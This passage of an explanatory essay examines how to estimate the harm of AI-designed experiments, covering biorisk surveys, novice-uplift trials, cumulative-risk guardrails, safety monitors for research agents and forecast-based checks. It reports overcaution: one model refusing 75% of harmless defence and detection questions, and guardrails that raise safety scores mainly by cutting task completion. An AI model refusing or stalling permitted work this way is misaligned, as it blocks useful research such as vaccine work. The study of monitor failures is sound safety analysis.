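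Safeguards can greatly change these estimates. In the institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This cuts the estimated increase over the 0.3% baseline by almost 90%. The harm from a published result therefore depends partly on what attackers can buy.

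### How much does information help a novice?

These forecasts depend on whether advice can make up for a lack of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the largest public randomised trial of this question, with 153 novices. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance, and found that help from mid-2025 language models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

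This result counts against the view that good scores on written tests translate directly into laboratory skill, but it does not show that AI help had no effect. If AI help doubled novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size with two equal groups would fail to detect the difference nearly four times in five.

The trial's result is also weak evidence about later models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues examined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Participants therefore lacked good advice as well as practical skill, and newer models have since fixed part of the advice problem.

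An estimate of h can therefore go out of date even if the result stays the same. In the earlier example, publication made a difference to 25 of 100 would-be misusers. If better AI advice enabled 10 of the 70 who could not apply the result to do so, publication would make a difference to 35, and the harm would rise by 40%.

### Dangers that a simulation misses

Suppose one possible result of an experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring and would cause 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from that result is 10 units. If a system simulates 1,000 results, there is a 37% chance that the dangerous one never appears and the system estimates the harm as zero. There is also a 37% chance that it appears exactly once, which gives the correct estimate. Otherwise, the estimate is at least twice the true value.

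Choosing among many designs makes the problem worse. If 100 equally informative designs all carry this danger, about 37 of them will look harmless and get higher penalised scores than the rest, so the system will tend to select designs whose danger it missed.

One remedy, called importance sampling, is to simulate dangerous results more often than they would occur and give each one less weight. If half of the simulated results are disasters, each disaster should count as 0.002 of a result. The average harm is still 10, but with 1,000 simulations the estimate will now be within about 0.6 of that 95% of the time. This works only if someone already knows which results would be dangerous and how likely they are.

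Extra simulations cannot reveal a result that none of the system's hypotheses allows. Suppose the hypotheses in the virus test concern only whether a change makes the virus spread more easily, but the change enables it to evade a vaccine. If the model doesn't include this outcome, its probability under the result distribution is zero, so it adds nothing to the expected information gain or to the hazard penalty, whatever the exchange rate. The score therefore leaves out a result that could be both the most informative and the most dangerous.

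A designer can reserve some probability for "something else". A 1% probability with an average harm of 500 adds 5 to the expected harm. But adding the same amount to every design would not change their ranking, and would only make the system more likely to run nothing. The reserve should be larger for unfamiliar organisms or methods. A laboratory could base it on its own record. For example, if its models had given almost no probability to 4 of its last 200 results, it could reserve 2%. However, this would not measure how often the surprising results were dangerous.

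### Harmless steps that add up

Two weak tests of the treatment were each safe alone but harmful together, because two favourable results made the second actor confident enough to act. The same problem arises when each experiment supplies a different part of a dangerous method. So h must depend on everything people already know and what they are likely to learn next.

Suppose building a weapon requires five facts, none of them public yet, and the weapon would do 100 units of harm once all five were public. The table shows how much harm each publication adds under two assumptions about the facts still missing.

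| Publication | Harm added if no other facts would come out | Harm added if each missing fact has a 50% chance of coming out |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | 0 | 3.1 |
| Second fact | 0 | 6.3 |
| Third fact | 0 | 12.5 |
| Fourth fact | 0 | 25 |
| Fifth fact | 100 | 50 |

A guardrail with a limit of 4 that ignored future discoveries would allow the first four facts and block only the fifth. By then, anyone who wanted the weapon would need just one more fact. If the guardrail accounted for future discoveries, it would stop at the second fact.

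The safety module in *SciTrace* keeps a running record of risk for a similar reason. Each check on the research agent adds any concerns to this record, along with one of five risk levels, from safe to blocked. The overall level is the highest so far, and it rises one more level when certain concerns occur together, such as possible misuse and the synthesis of a hazardous substance. A second component examines each tool use together with all earlier ones, because looking up a pathogen's genome and searching a database of antibiotic resistance, for example, may each seem harmless but together suggest dangerous work.

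The researchers tested the system on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks involving risky tools. Compared with an earlier system whose checks did not share information, it raised the share of safe tool use by an average of 14.3 percentage points. It also caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that the earlier system's monitor missed. Most of the improvement in tool use came from checking sequences. With one of the four language models, sequence checking alone raised the share of safe tool use from 78.1% to 89.7%, while the shared record alone raised it to 79.2%.

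All four language models dated from 2024, and newer ones might be better at both research and safety checks. More fundamentally, the record lasts for only one run. If one laboratory found the first three facts and another found the rest, neither record would contain the whole sequence. A shared record could contain it, but would also be a guide to the dangerous method and would need protection.

### How well AI systems judge harm

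Someone has to judge each possible result, and an automated system would probably give much of this work to a language model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tested how well such models judge dangerous scientific answers. They wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields and scored each answer as

severity × (executability + new risk)/8

Severity, from 1 to 5, measures how dangerous the question is. Executability, from 1 to 4, measures whether someone could follow the answer. New risk, also from 1 to 4, measures how much the answer adds to what is easy to find and put together from public sources. An answer rated 4, 3 and 2 on these scales scores 2.5, and a refusal scores zero. New risk resembles the comparison behind h(y), because it discounts what an attacker could easily learn elsewhere.

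Three doctoral students with relevant expertise rated answers to 173 of the questions. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the students' ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Their automated method reached 0.774, compared with 0.407 for the best existing method. That comparison favours their method, because the students' ratings were combined using the same formula that the method uses. A fairer comparison is between two ways of using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agreement with the students was 0.397 when it was asked directly for the new risk in an answer, and 0.722 when it first extracted technical claims and searched for public sources.

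This is encouraging, but the model was given a complete answer. A system that estimates h(y) must first predict what an experiment might find, then predict what people would do with that finding. A short factual finding can also be dangerous even if it contains no instructions.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave AI agents simulated office and household tasks under three conditions: the agents had no forecasts of the consequences of their actions, could ask for forecasts, or had to pass a forecast-based check before acting. The table gives the office results as scores out of 100.

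| Agent's model | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, compulsory check | Task completion, no forecasts | Task completion, compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

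The compulsory check made all four agents safer in the office tasks, but it required processing about six times as much text as working without forecasts. In the household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four agents.

The safety gains did not always come from accurate forecasts. An agent that gets little done also has fewer chances to break a rule. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the feedback to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 but completion dropped to 13.7.

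In a separate test of seven forecasting models, models often had high overall accuracy but missed risky actions. If 5% of actions are risky, a forecaster that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but detects none of the risky ones. Several models also became much worse at detecting risky actions beyond the first step. The longest forecasts covered six recorded actions, whereas the harm from a virus result could depend on the decisions of many strangers over several years. That is probably harder to predict, though the test did not measure it.

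### Caution, human review and false alarms

One response to uncertain estimates is to use a deliberately high one. Suppose nine forecasters put the expected harm of an experiment at 1 and a tenth puts it at 40. The median is 1 and the mean is 4.9. If the limit is 4, the experiment would pass on the median but fail on the mean or the highest estimate. The median is a poor choice for preventing disasters, because it would stay at 1 even if the tenth forecaster said 4,000. But using the highest estimate would let one mistaken forecaster block almost any experiment.

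Caution also blocks useful work. Li and colleagues wrote 600 harmless questions about defence, detection or emergency response that used the same alarming words as their hazardous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 75% of the harmless questions and only 55% of the hazardous ones. OpenAI's o3 did much better, refusing 17% of the harmless questions and 82% of the hazardous ones. Newer models have replaced both, but the comparison shows that a high refusal rate is not evidence of good judgment. Such mistakes could block work on vaccines and detection that would reduce harm.

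False alarms are especially common when dangerous experiments are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed experiments are dangerous, and a filter flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous experiments and 99 harmless ones. If each harmless experiment is worth 3, blocking all the flagged experiments loses 297. Blocking them is worthwhile only if each dangerous experiment would do a net harm of more than 33. A filter this inaccurate is therefore useful against disasters, but it would lose more value than it saves if used against hazards like the perfect public test of the treatment, whose net harm is 2.

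Human review can recover much of the lost research. Experts in the *SciHazard* study needed about 1.5 hours to rate each item and another 0.6 hours for each round of checking. With one round of checking, reviewing the 108 flagged proposals would take about 230 hours, compared with 2,100 for all 1,000. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the proposals that passed, because otherwise they would have no chance of seeing the dangerous experiment that the filter missed.

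Reviewers also need well-chosen questions. When the experts gave a single rating for overall harm, their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they rated executability and new risk separately and the researchers combined the ratings, agreement rose to 0.83. Reviewers of experiments could separately estimate how likely each result is, who could use it and how much harm those people could do. They might still agree on the wrong answer, because there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.
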